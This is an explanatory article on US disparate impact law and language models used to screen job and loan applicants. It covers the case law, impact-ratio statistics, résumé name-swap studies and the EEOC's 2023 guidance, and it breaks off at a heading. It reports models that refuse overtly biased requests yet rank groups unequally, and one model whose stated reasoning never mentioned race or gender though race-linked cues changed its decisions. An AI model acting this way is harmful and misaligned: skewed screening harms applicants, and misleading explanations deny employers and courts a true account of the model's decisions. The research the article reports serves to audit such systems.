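# Disparate Impact Law and Language Models in Hiring and Lending

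## How the law judges unequal outcomes

Disparate impact is a form of discrimination in United States law that a court can find without proof of intent. It arises when an employer or lender uses a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, and has no sufficient justification for it. A protected group shares a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Courts developed the doctrine in cases about school diplomas and written aptitude tests. It now bears on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can write assessments of résumés and loan applications. Developers train many of these models to refuse openly biased requests, such as an instruction to discard every applicant of one race, but a model that refuses may still rank one group's applicants below another's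 when a recruiter asks only for a shortlist.

Disparate treatment, the more familiar idea, is intentional discrimination, or treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor summarised the usual order of argument. A rejected applicant ordinarily begins by showing that the employer turned her down and kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer then need only produce some evidence of a legitimate reason, which the applicant must prove is a pretext. The burden of persuading the court about intent stays with her. She has strong evidence if the employer told its recruiters or its model to mark down women, but very little if it asked a model for the best twenty candidates and received a list with few women on it. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*,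 a law review essay on AI in general, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) argue that the opacity of complex systems makes intent very hard to prove against either developers or users, which leaves disparate impact as the main legal way to challenge the disparities these systems produce.

The European Union's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. It too requires no proof of intent, though EU law has its own rules on when the burden of proof shifts to the employer or lender.

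### From *Griggs* to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The main US statute on discrimination at work is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. A federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces it. Congress did not mention disparate impact in the original text. The doctrine came out of a dispute at a power station in Draper, North Carolina.

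Until July 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at a North Carolina power plant only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require new employees in any department but Labor to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high school diploma. A few months later, it let existing workers without a diploma qualify for the better departments by passing tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. Thirteen Black employees sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Figures before the Court showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school as of the 1960 census, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white test-takers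 and 6% of Black test-takers passed a battery that included the same two tests. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do the work satisfactorily without a diploma, and the company had never studied whether its requirements predicted performance.

The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" a procedure that holds minority groups back and does not measure ability to do the job. An employer could keep such a requirement only by showing business necessity, meaning that it was related to the job and consistent with the needs of the business.

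Title VII permits employers to use a "professionally developed ability test" that they do not design, intend or use to discriminate. Duke Power argued that this provision covered its tests, which it had bought from professionals. The Court in *Griggs* read the provision as protecting only job-related tests. It adopted the EEOC's position that the expertise of whoever prepared a test does not by itself justify using it. An employer that buys a screening model from a well-regarded vendor, the company that makes or sells the tool, is in much the same position as Duke Power, because the vendor's reputation is not evidence that the model measures anything the job requires.

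Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court set out three steps of proof that are still in use. The claimant must first prove that a test selects people in a racial pattern significantly different from that of the applicant pool. This initial showing, called a prima facie case, obliges the employer to prove that the test is job related. If the employer does so, the claimant can still show that another test or selection device would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect.

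Both cases concerned fixed requirements. Clara Watson's employer, a Texas bank with about 80 employees, had no precise criteria for promotion and relied on the judgement of supervisors. White supervisors turned her down four times. The bank and the federal government argued that disparate impact did not apply to such decisions. All eight justices who took part in *Watson* disagreed. O'Connor reasoned that if discretion exempted a selection system from the doctrine, Duke Power could have kept its diploma rule and its tests and escaped liability by adding a brief interview. The company could then have given the tests almost as much weight as it liked, so long as they were not absolutely decisive. The same reasoning applies fairly easily to an employer whose model ranks applicants and whose recruiter gives the list only a cursory review.

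The justices disagreed, however, about what each side must prove, and their disagreement reflects the main objection to the doctrine. O'Connor and three colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect an employer to discover and explain every innocent cause of a statistical imbalance. They warned that prudent employers would quietly hire by quota to avoid ruinous litigation, although Congress had provided in Title VII that employers need not give preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. They therefore wanted to require claimants to identify the specific practice at fault, and employers only to produce evidence of a justification. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for three justices, argued that the statistics in a disparate impact case directly establish the harm, so the employer should have to prove that the practice is justified.

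O'Connor's position won a majority the following year in a case about Alaskan salmon canneries. Filipino and Alaska Native workers filled most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, and mostly white workers held the better-paid jobs elsewhere in the plants. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that comparing those two workforces proved nothing about hiring, because the racial make-up of the canning lines did not show how many qualified nonwhite accountants or boat captains were available. The proper comparison is generally between the people who hold the jobs in question and the qualified people in the relevant labor market or, failing that, the otherwise-qualified applicants. The majority also required claimants to tie the disparity to specific practices, and it left them with the burden of persuasion even on the employer's justification.

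Congress responded with the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*. It found that *Wards Cove* had weakened federal civil rights protections, and it said it aimed to restore business necessity and job-relatedness as the Court had understood them before 1989. The Act kept the decision's comparison with qualified people and its requirement that plaintiffs identify a particular practice, but added an exception to that requirement.

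### Who must prove what

Title VII now sets out the burdens of proof in section 2000e-2(k) of title 42 of the United States Code. The claimant must demonstrate that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". The statute defines demonstrating as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, which means bringing the evidence and convincing the court with it. The employer can end the case at this stage by demonstrating that the practice does not cause the gap, and it then does not have to justify the practice.

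If the claimant succeeds, the burden shifts to the employer to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The same definition of "demonstrate" applies, so a plausible explanation is not enough. For a language model, the natural evidence would be a validation study, which formally checks whether the model's scores predict job performance. In *Watson* the justices accepted that employers may use other proof, and Blackmun mentioned expert testimony and prior successful experience. An employer that recently adopted a general-purpose model for a job it has never studied may have none of this evidence.

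A claimant who loses on business necessity can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. Congress tied this concept to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. If the employer uses a language model, alternatives might include a different model, revised instructions, or the same model with less information about each applicant. Testing these alternatives on old applications takes few resources, but a claimant would usually need the employer's data to do it.

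Business necessity is a defence only to disparate impact. Title VII expressly bars an employer from using it against a claim of intentional discrimination.

A claimant must ordinarily show that each "particular practice" she challenges causes a disparity. Under an exception to this requirement, the court may treat the employer's whole decision-making process as one practice if she can demonstrate that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". Duke Power's diploma rule and its tests were easy to analyze separately, since anyone could count who failed which. A language model that reads a résumé against a job description and returns "7 out of 10" does not score education, experience and writing separately and add them up in a form that a claimant could inspect. Even if it lists reasons for its score, the list is more generated text and may not describe what produced the number.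 Without the exception, a claimant who could prove a large gap in the scores might still lose because she could not name the element responsible.

To use this exception, the claimant must prove that the elements are inseparable, and an employer with good records may be able to show otherwise. Suppose an applicant passes a questionnaire about work permits, then a model's score, then a recruiter's review, then an interview. If the employer logs who drops out at each step, the four steps are separable, and the claimant must identify the one that causes the disparity. If she identifies the model, whose inner workings are opaque, she can argue that it is itself a particular practice, as a written test would be, or that its inner elements cannot be separated and the court should take them together. An employer might reply that the elements can be separated, because anyone can change one line of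 a résumé and run the model again. The statute does not settle the point, because it does not define "capable of separation."

These provisions remain in force, although the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidance on them unconstitutional in June 2026. Morenoff (2026) calls the opinion's constitutional analysis admirable. The National Women's Law Center points out that the opinion binds executive agencies and not courts. Lending falls under other statutes. According to a January 2026 report by Bains, a civil rights lawyer, for the advocacy group The Leadership Conference, most federal disparate impact statutes follow a similar three-part order, but they differ in the exact standards and in who carries which burden.

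### Measuring the gap

A prima facie case usually rests on statistics, and one of the main measures is the impact ratio. This is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who pass the step) divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose a language model scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the employer advances the 520 with the highest scores, 300 from group A and 220 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so group B's impact ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. With 300 applicants advancing from group A, group B would have needed 240 to reach 0.80.

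The other measure compares the gap between the two rates with what chance alone would produce. Even if group membership had no bearing on the outcome, the rates would rarely match exactly. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce. Across both groups 26% of applicants advance, so the standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.0196. The observed gap of 0.08 is about 4.1 times that. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, roughly once in 20,000 tries. With 100 applicants in each group and the same two rates, the standard error is about 0.062, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least as large about one time in five.

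| Applicants in each group | Number who advance (A and B) | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 and 220 | 0.73 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 30 and 22 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 and 29,000 | 0.97 | 4.9 |

The impact ratio measures the size of a gap but not the strength of the evidence for it. In the small pool, two more successes for group B would raise the ratio from 0.73 to 0.80, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. The number of standard errors indicates whether a gap is likely to be luck, but not whether it is large enough to matter. In the pool of 100,000, a difference of one percentage point easily passes the four-fifths rule, yet it is almost certainly not luck. A model that screens for many employers at once will generate pools of that size, where tiny differences will be highly statistically significant.

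The impact ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a step, the ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, yet the second group fails five times as often. A ranking has no selection rate until someone chooses a cutoff, and the ratio among the top 20 may differ a good deal from the ratio among the top 500.

Courts have never adopted either measure as a fixed test. O'Connor's plurality opinion in *Watson* observed that the four-fifths rule had served courts only as a rule of thumb, and declined to set a number of standard deviations that would establish a prima facie case. Bains reports that a disparity is now typically considered significant if it has less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, which corresponds to about two standard errors. In the example, the disparity is significant in the larger pool but not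 in the smaller one, although the rates are identical. At rates of 30% and 22%, the disparity becomes significant with about 230 applicants in each group. A small employer's records may therefore never yield a significant result, even if its tool is heavily skewed.

Neither number shows why the gap exists. If more people in group B lack a licence the job requires, the comparison is poor, and the same plurality noted that statistics from a pool that includes unqualified applicants have little value as evidence. The numbers also don't show whether the scores predict good work, which the employer must prove, or whether a better tool exists.

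### What a language model adds

Employers were screening applicants with algorithms well before language models arrived, and Banks and colleagues expect human and machine decisions to become so intertwined that they are hard to separate. A language model may summarise each application in a paragraph, score it against the job description, rank all the applications, or recommend whom to interview or which loan to approve. In each case, a person can still officially make the decision.

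The person using a model's output has more say in some decisions than in others. A recruiter who has 500 ranked applications and time to read only 30 leaves the other 470 decisions to the model. A loan officer who receives a recommendation can overrule it, and the lender's records may show how often that happens. The effect of summaries is the hardest to measure because a summary doesn't give applicants a pass or fail result. If a model describes one group's experience in slightly flatter terms, the effect appears only in the choices of the people who read the summaries, and a claimant would have to trace it back to the summaries.

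Surface alignment is training or instruction that makes a model decline openly discriminatory requests, whatever its decisions look like in aggregate. Such a model will probably refuse to reject applicants with foreign names, and may briefly explain discrimination law. But the refusal depends on the wording of the request. "Rank these 40 résumés for the accounts job" contains nothing objectionable, so the model ranks them using whatever associations it absorbed from its training text. Any disparity emerges only across hundreds of rankings, and no single answer need look biased.

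Those associations can work through proxies, inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic without naming it. Banks and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model predicts default without receiving an applicant's race. The model learns that people who shop at certain retailers, bank with certain institutions or live in certain census tracts default more often. Because of residential segregation and unequal inherited wealth, those facts are also strongly associated with race, so the model reproduces a racial disparity while working as designed. A résumé contains at least as many such signals. Even if an employer deletes the applicant's first name, the résumé may still include a postcode, a college, a women's sports team, a two-year gap, and phrasing typical of someone who learned English as an adult.

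A proxy can be a legitimate input. A gap in employment may correlate with sex and also, for some jobs, with how current a person's skills are. A diploma correlated with race in North Carolina in 1965, but an employer could have justified requiring one for some jobs. Duke Power lost because it could not show that its diploma requirement was related to the work. Once a claimant has shown unequal outcomes, an employer that relies on a model's ranking must likewise prove that the ranking is related to the work.

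## Résumé experiments with language models

People often report egalitarian views on questionnaires but show stereotyped associations on tests that measure bias indirectly. After developers trained language models to decline openly biased requests, researchers began looking for the same discrepancy in the models. They then studied hiring, mostly by giving a model the same résumé under different names.

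### Stated and revealed bias

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave several language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard American English. They asked what the writer was like but never mentioned race. The models attached more negative traits to speakers of African American English than people had attached to African Americans in any recorded experiment, and matched those speakers with less prestigious jobs. When asked openly about African Americans, the same models gave more positive descriptions. Training on human preferences, a common alignment method, widened the gap between how the models described African Americans and how they judged speakers of African American English.

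Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones still connect dialect with origin. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) describes word-association tests of seven models on Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch. All seven linked its vocabulary to names typical of people with a migration background. The link was minimal in Qwen3-30B and strongest in larger, newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. It grew stronger when the prompts named the ethnic categories. The association does not necessarily reflect a negative attitude, since Straattaal may really be more common among people with migrant parents. But it means that a capable model can guess an applicant's origin from a cover letter, which makes writing style a proxy for origin.

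*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024 preprint; later version in *PNAS*, 2025) is the best-known test of models that pass standard bias checks. It adapts psychology's implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas. Because a model has no useful reaction time, the researchers gave it two names, such as John and Sara, and asked it to put one of them next to each word in a list. They also asked models to decide between two people in short scenarios. Across eight models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, they found widespread stereotyped pairings, which helped to predict the models' decisions in the scenarios.

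The models can apparently recognise their bias when questioned. *Could you be wrong* (2025) repeated one of these word tests with ChatGPT and then asked it, "Could you be wrong?" ChatGPT immediately identified the bias in its own list, but a recruiter who receives a ranking has no particular reason to ask. The title of *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) indicates that more reasoning before the answer may also help, though only for some biases.

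Pairing "kitchen" with Sara is still a long way from rejecting Sara for a job.

### The same résumé under different names

Economists have sent employers fictitious applications for decades, changing only details such as the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) takes its human baseline from two of these experiments. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that applications with distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points across about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms.

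Early tests of language models found a similar skew. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, treated screening as a search problem. Three models converted each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the résumés with embeddings closest to the job description's ranked highest. The models favored white-associated names by a statistically significant margin in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%, and Black men did worst. Because these are percentages of statistical tests, not of applicants, they show how consistent the skew was but not how many people would have lost an interview because of it.

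Results were more mixed for models that write answers. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but scored Black men lower than comparable candidates. The researchers estimated that such differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points at a given score cutoff.

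Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used the real résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application to signal four racial groups and two genders. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated these versions from 1 to 5. The models generally gave women moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher ratings than White ones. The pattern remained when the researchers told GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, and when they moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

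Gao and colleagues ran the widest recent test, covering fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidate profiles for each posting. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, said yes only to the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only to the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, somewhat larger than the gap Kline and colleagues found among human employers. In the other 94% of pairs, GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer.

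No model released in 2024 or later showed a significant gap in favour of White names. Nine showed one in favour of Black names, though two of these gaps lose significance after a correction for the number of models tested. The largest was 3.01 points, in Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Four other models, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no reliable difference. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

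A three-point gap between two groups' pass rates may be minor or serious in law, depending on how high the rates are. If the rates are 60% and 57%, the impact ratio is 0.95. If they are 10% and 7%, the ratio is 0.70, and the employer fails the four-fifths rule.

In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues hypothesize that the newer pattern comes from training meant to remove bias. Gao and colleagues consider their own results consistent with this hypothesis. Neither team compared the same model before and after such training, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

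### Company details and selective hiring

An employer might respond to these results by telling the model not to discriminate, which works in simple tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four anti-bias instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The instructions brought racial and gender gaps close to zero when the prompt contained little beyond the résumé and the request.

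They then made the prompt more like one an employer would write. They added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, and kept the anti-bias instructions. With Meta's details in the prompt and a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates by race. In the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap went from 2 points to 11. When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back once the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that last condition the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.)

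Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it. A racial gap also appeared in a test where they removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni group. Candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, did better than candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but weakening the model's internal representation of race also reduced this gap, which suggests that race accounted for at least part of it.

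The models' written explanations did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer that keeps such explanations as a record of its reasons would have neutral statements about skills and experience whether or not the decisions were skewed, so the record would be weak evidence for either side.

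A claimant might propose something like this adjustment as a less discriminatory alternative. A model processes text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over inputs signalling White candidates and over inputs signalling Black candidates, and took the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they moved its numbers to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. Gaps fell to under 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all cases. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The technique requires access to the model's internals. An employer renting a commercial model normally lacks that access, though the vendor may have it. Karvonen and Marks measured the gap between versions of the same résumé, so their results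 do not show how the adjustment would change real applicants' pass rates.

### Whether the models pick the better candidate

All these experiments hold qualifications constant, so they cannot show whether a model recognises better ones, which matters for the employer's business necessity defence. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested nine models on pairs of résumés with unequal and equal qualifications. From 186 real job descriptions, they generated résumés that met the stated requirements, then made better versions by adding preferred qualifications or worse versions by removing required ones. They also made reworded copies with equal qualifications and different demographic signals. A sound screener should choose the better résumé in an unequal pair and decline to choose in an equal one.

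When the résumés differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 98% or 99% of pairs. With a single difference, GPT-5 was right in 83% to 90% of pairs and Claude in 87% to 93%, depending on which model had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B was right only about half the time. In most errors, the model failed to choose either candidate, and it chose the weaker one much less often. On real résumés from an online forum, accuracy was about nine points lower on average.

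When two candidates were equally qualified, most of the models still picked one in more than a tenth of cases, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When forced to choose, the models selected White men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even. An employer could show a court results like these as evidence that its model assesses qualifications correctly. They would not be a full validation study, because nobody was hired and the researchers could not check whether the preferred candidates did the job well.

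### Why the findings differ

| Study | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match résumés to job descriptions | White and male names ahead |
| An and colleagues | 5 | Score a résumé | Women ahead, Black men behind |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 | Rate a teaching application from 1 to 5 | Women and minority candidates moderately ahead |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models | Decide on an interview, with company details | Black and female candidates ahead by up to 12 points |
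| Castleman and colleagues | 9 | Choose between two equal résumés | White men chosen least, GPT-5 nearly even |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | Answer yes or no to one profile | White and male names ahead in GPT-3.5, small or reversed gaps later |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, which return numbers, and training a chatbot to answer politely does not necessarily change how an embedding model measures similarity. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) compared the "fast" and "slow" versions of several commercial chatbots, and on a fraud-related job the gap in ChatGPT's ratings changed direction between the two. Results also vary by occupation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, and seven scored men lower in at least one industry.

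But the choice of model cannot explain all the differences between studies, because GPT-3.5 gave opposite results in two of them. It favoured White and male names when Gao and colleagues asked for one word about a short profile. When Gaebler and colleagues asked it for a summary and several ratings of a full application, it rated minority and female candidates higher. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but they also gave it quite different tasks.

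Scoring and ranking can also give different results. A model that scores candidates one at a time may give two of them the same 8 out of 10, but a model that ranks them must put one first. Bai and colleagues tested paired decisions because psychologists had found that comparing two candidates reveals implicit bias better than judging each alone. Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *FAIRE* on résumés with altered racial and gender cues. They found some bias in every model, though its size and direction varied widely. Side-by-side comparison also introduces an error unrelated to any protected characteristic, because the order in which two CVs appear can affect which one the model chooses. Rozado (2026) studied this effect in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. A careful test therefore has to show each pair in both orders.

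Names are an imperfect signal. A model's score for a résumé may change slightly when one White-sounding name replaces another, or when the résumé contains a typo. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares demographic effects with a "noise floor", the variation in scores that such trivial changes cause. A gap below that floor is weak evidence of an effect of race or sex.

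A published result about a model is poor evidence about an employer's own system, because a different job, a stricter cutoff or a paragraph about company culture may widen or reverse the gap. Most of the tests also cover only Black and White candidates and two genders, so they provide very little evidence about age or disability.

### Reviewers who see the model's advice

Many employers would answer that a person makes the final decision. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. Like the brief interview Justice O'Connor imagined in *Watson*, such a review protects applicants only if reviewers correct the model's skew.

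Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the United States complete a total of 1,526 screening exercises. In each one, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with equally good work histories, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose more people from one group than the other. The researchers used simulated AI recommendations so that they could control how biased the recommendations were, and they based the "moderate" level of bias on the behaviour of real embedding models.

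For high-status jobs, participants without advice chose a White majority 49% of the time. This rose to 75% with advice that moderately favoured White candidates and 90% with advice that recommended only White candidates. Equivalent advice against White candidates reduced it to 25% and 9%. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. When it was total, participants followed the recommendations slightly less closely, but still did so most of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor quality shifted towards them in some conditions.

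Recruiters would probably be somewhat less compliant than the participants in the experiment, who came from an online panel. Many had little experience of hiring, and nobody's job depended on the result. More importantly, the four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. Advice may carry less weight when one candidate is clearly better. But shortlisting often means choosing between similar candidates, and a reviewer with a minute per résumé has little besides the advice to help them decide. Some of the same researchers argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop are therefore inadequate.

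Completing an implicit association test before the screening seemed to raise the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. An employer relying on human review would do better to record how often its reviewers overrule the model, and for which candidates.

### From name swaps to pass rates

A name-swap test measures whether a model treats a résumé differently when only the name changes, while disparate impact law concerns whether groups of actual applicants passed at different rates. Real applicants differ in much more than their names, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

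Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 600 people in group A but only 350 in group B have an unbroken employment record. A model that doesn't use names advances 40% of applicants with an unbroken record and 10% of everyone else, or 280 people from group A and 205 from group B. A second model does the same but adds a bonus for names typical of group B, just large enough to advance another 75 applicants from that group, bringing its total to 280.

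| Model | Group A pass rate | Group B pass rate | Impact ratio | Gap in a name-swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores names | 28% | 20.5% | 0.73 | None |
| Adds a bonus for group B names | 28% | 28% | 1.00 | 7.5 points |

The first model has a perfect name-swap result but fails the four-fifths rule. The gap is about 3.9 standard errors, so a rejected applicant from group B could use these figures for a prima facie case, and the employer would have to show that an unbroken record matters for the job. The second model has equal pass rates but scores group A applicants lower because of their names. Title VII protects people of every race, so a group A applicant might bring a disparate treatment claim, though intent would be hard to prove if the employer never knew about the bonus.

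Gaebler and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same Texas applications. Among the real applicants, GPT-3.5's impact ratios depended on the cutoff. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating of 5 more often than White applicants, but White applicants more often received at least a 4, and all three groups received at least a 3 at nearly the same rate. With only 801 people, the estimates were too imprecise for firm conclusions. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the applications. The impact ratios barely changed, and language models could still infer race and gender from what remained. Gaebler and colleagues therefore call the name-swap test "typically a conservative measure of disparate impact".

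The swap test can still help the claimant in a disparate impact case prove causation. If scores fall when only the name changes, differences in qualifications cannot be the reason. A test that finds no difference helps the employer much less, because it rules out only one of the ways a model can disadvantage a group.

Large datasets on real applicants are rare. The largest so far comes from a Stanford-led study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which does not involve language models. It analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games, made by the vendor pymetrics, that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish current employees' game results from those of other people in its database.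 The games contain no names or colleges, and the company tried to remove bias from every model.

Across all applications, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately, as the federal guidelines do. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions. By that measure, 10.62% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. Without the correction, the share of positions was 17.6%. A vendor that pools its clients' results could therefore report a ratio above 0.80 even if some of those clients have positions with adverse impact.

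*New Stanford Study Reveals Bias In AI Hiring Tools* (Culotta, 2026), a law firm's note to employers, overstates the Stanford study's legal value by arguing that it strengthens each element of a disparate impact claim. The study's figures could help a claimant with the prima facie case, although the researchers probably undercounted the affected positions because only about 40% of the applicants had reported their race. Business necessity and the existence of a less discriminatory alternative require other evidence, because the researchers had no measure of how well the classifiers predicted performance and could not tell whether such an alternative existed.

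## The EEOC's guidance on AI hiring tools and its withdrawal

In May 2023 the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, published *Select Issues* to explain how the statute applies to hiring software. It was a technical assistance document, written as questions and answers and without the force of law. It drew mainly on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule and were adopted by the EEOC and three other federal bodies in 1978.

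### What the 2023 guidance told employers

The Uniform Guidelines cover any "selection procedure" that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. The EEOC took this to include software that informs a decision as well as software that makes one. A ranking that a recruiter consults would therefore count, even if the recruiter makes the final choice.

In the document's worked example, 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 White and 12 Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, giving an impact ratio of 0.50, which could be evidence of discrimination. (The gap is about 3.1 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation even in a pool this small.) The EEOC warned that passing the four-fifths rule does not make a tool lawful, and suggested that employers ask vendors whether they relied on that rule or on a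 test of statistical significance.

An employer could be liable for a tool that a vendor designed or ran, even if the vendor had wrongly assured the employer that the tool was not skewed. The EEOC also noted that developing an algorithm may produce several versions that work about equally well. An employer that considered a less discriminatory version but did not adopt it might be liable. When an employer tests a language model on old applications, each set of instructions it tries is arguably such a version, and a claimant could use the employer's notes on those tests as evidence.

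The guidance dealt only with detecting a gap. It expressly left aside whether a tool measures anything the job requires.

### iTutorGroup, a case of intent

Three months later the EEOC settled a lawsuit that lawyers and journalists often described as its first over AI in hiring. The defendant, iTutorGroup, hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC's complaint, the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant discovered the rule by reapplying with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details, and getting an interview. The company paid $365,000 and denied wrongdoing.

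The EEOC brought the case as one of disparate treatment under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over. Someone had chosen the age thresholds in the alleged rule, and the software only applied them. The rule would have been just as unlawful if applied by hand. Because it used age itself rather than a neutral requirement, the agency did not need to compare selection rates or ask whether a requirement was related to the job.

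A language model with surface alignment would probably refuse to apply a rule like iTutorGroup's, and refusing might spare an employer this kind of lawsuit. Surface alignment would not help if the employer asked for the best 20 applicants and the model ranked older people lower because their degrees dated from the 1980s.

### From removing documents to closing cases

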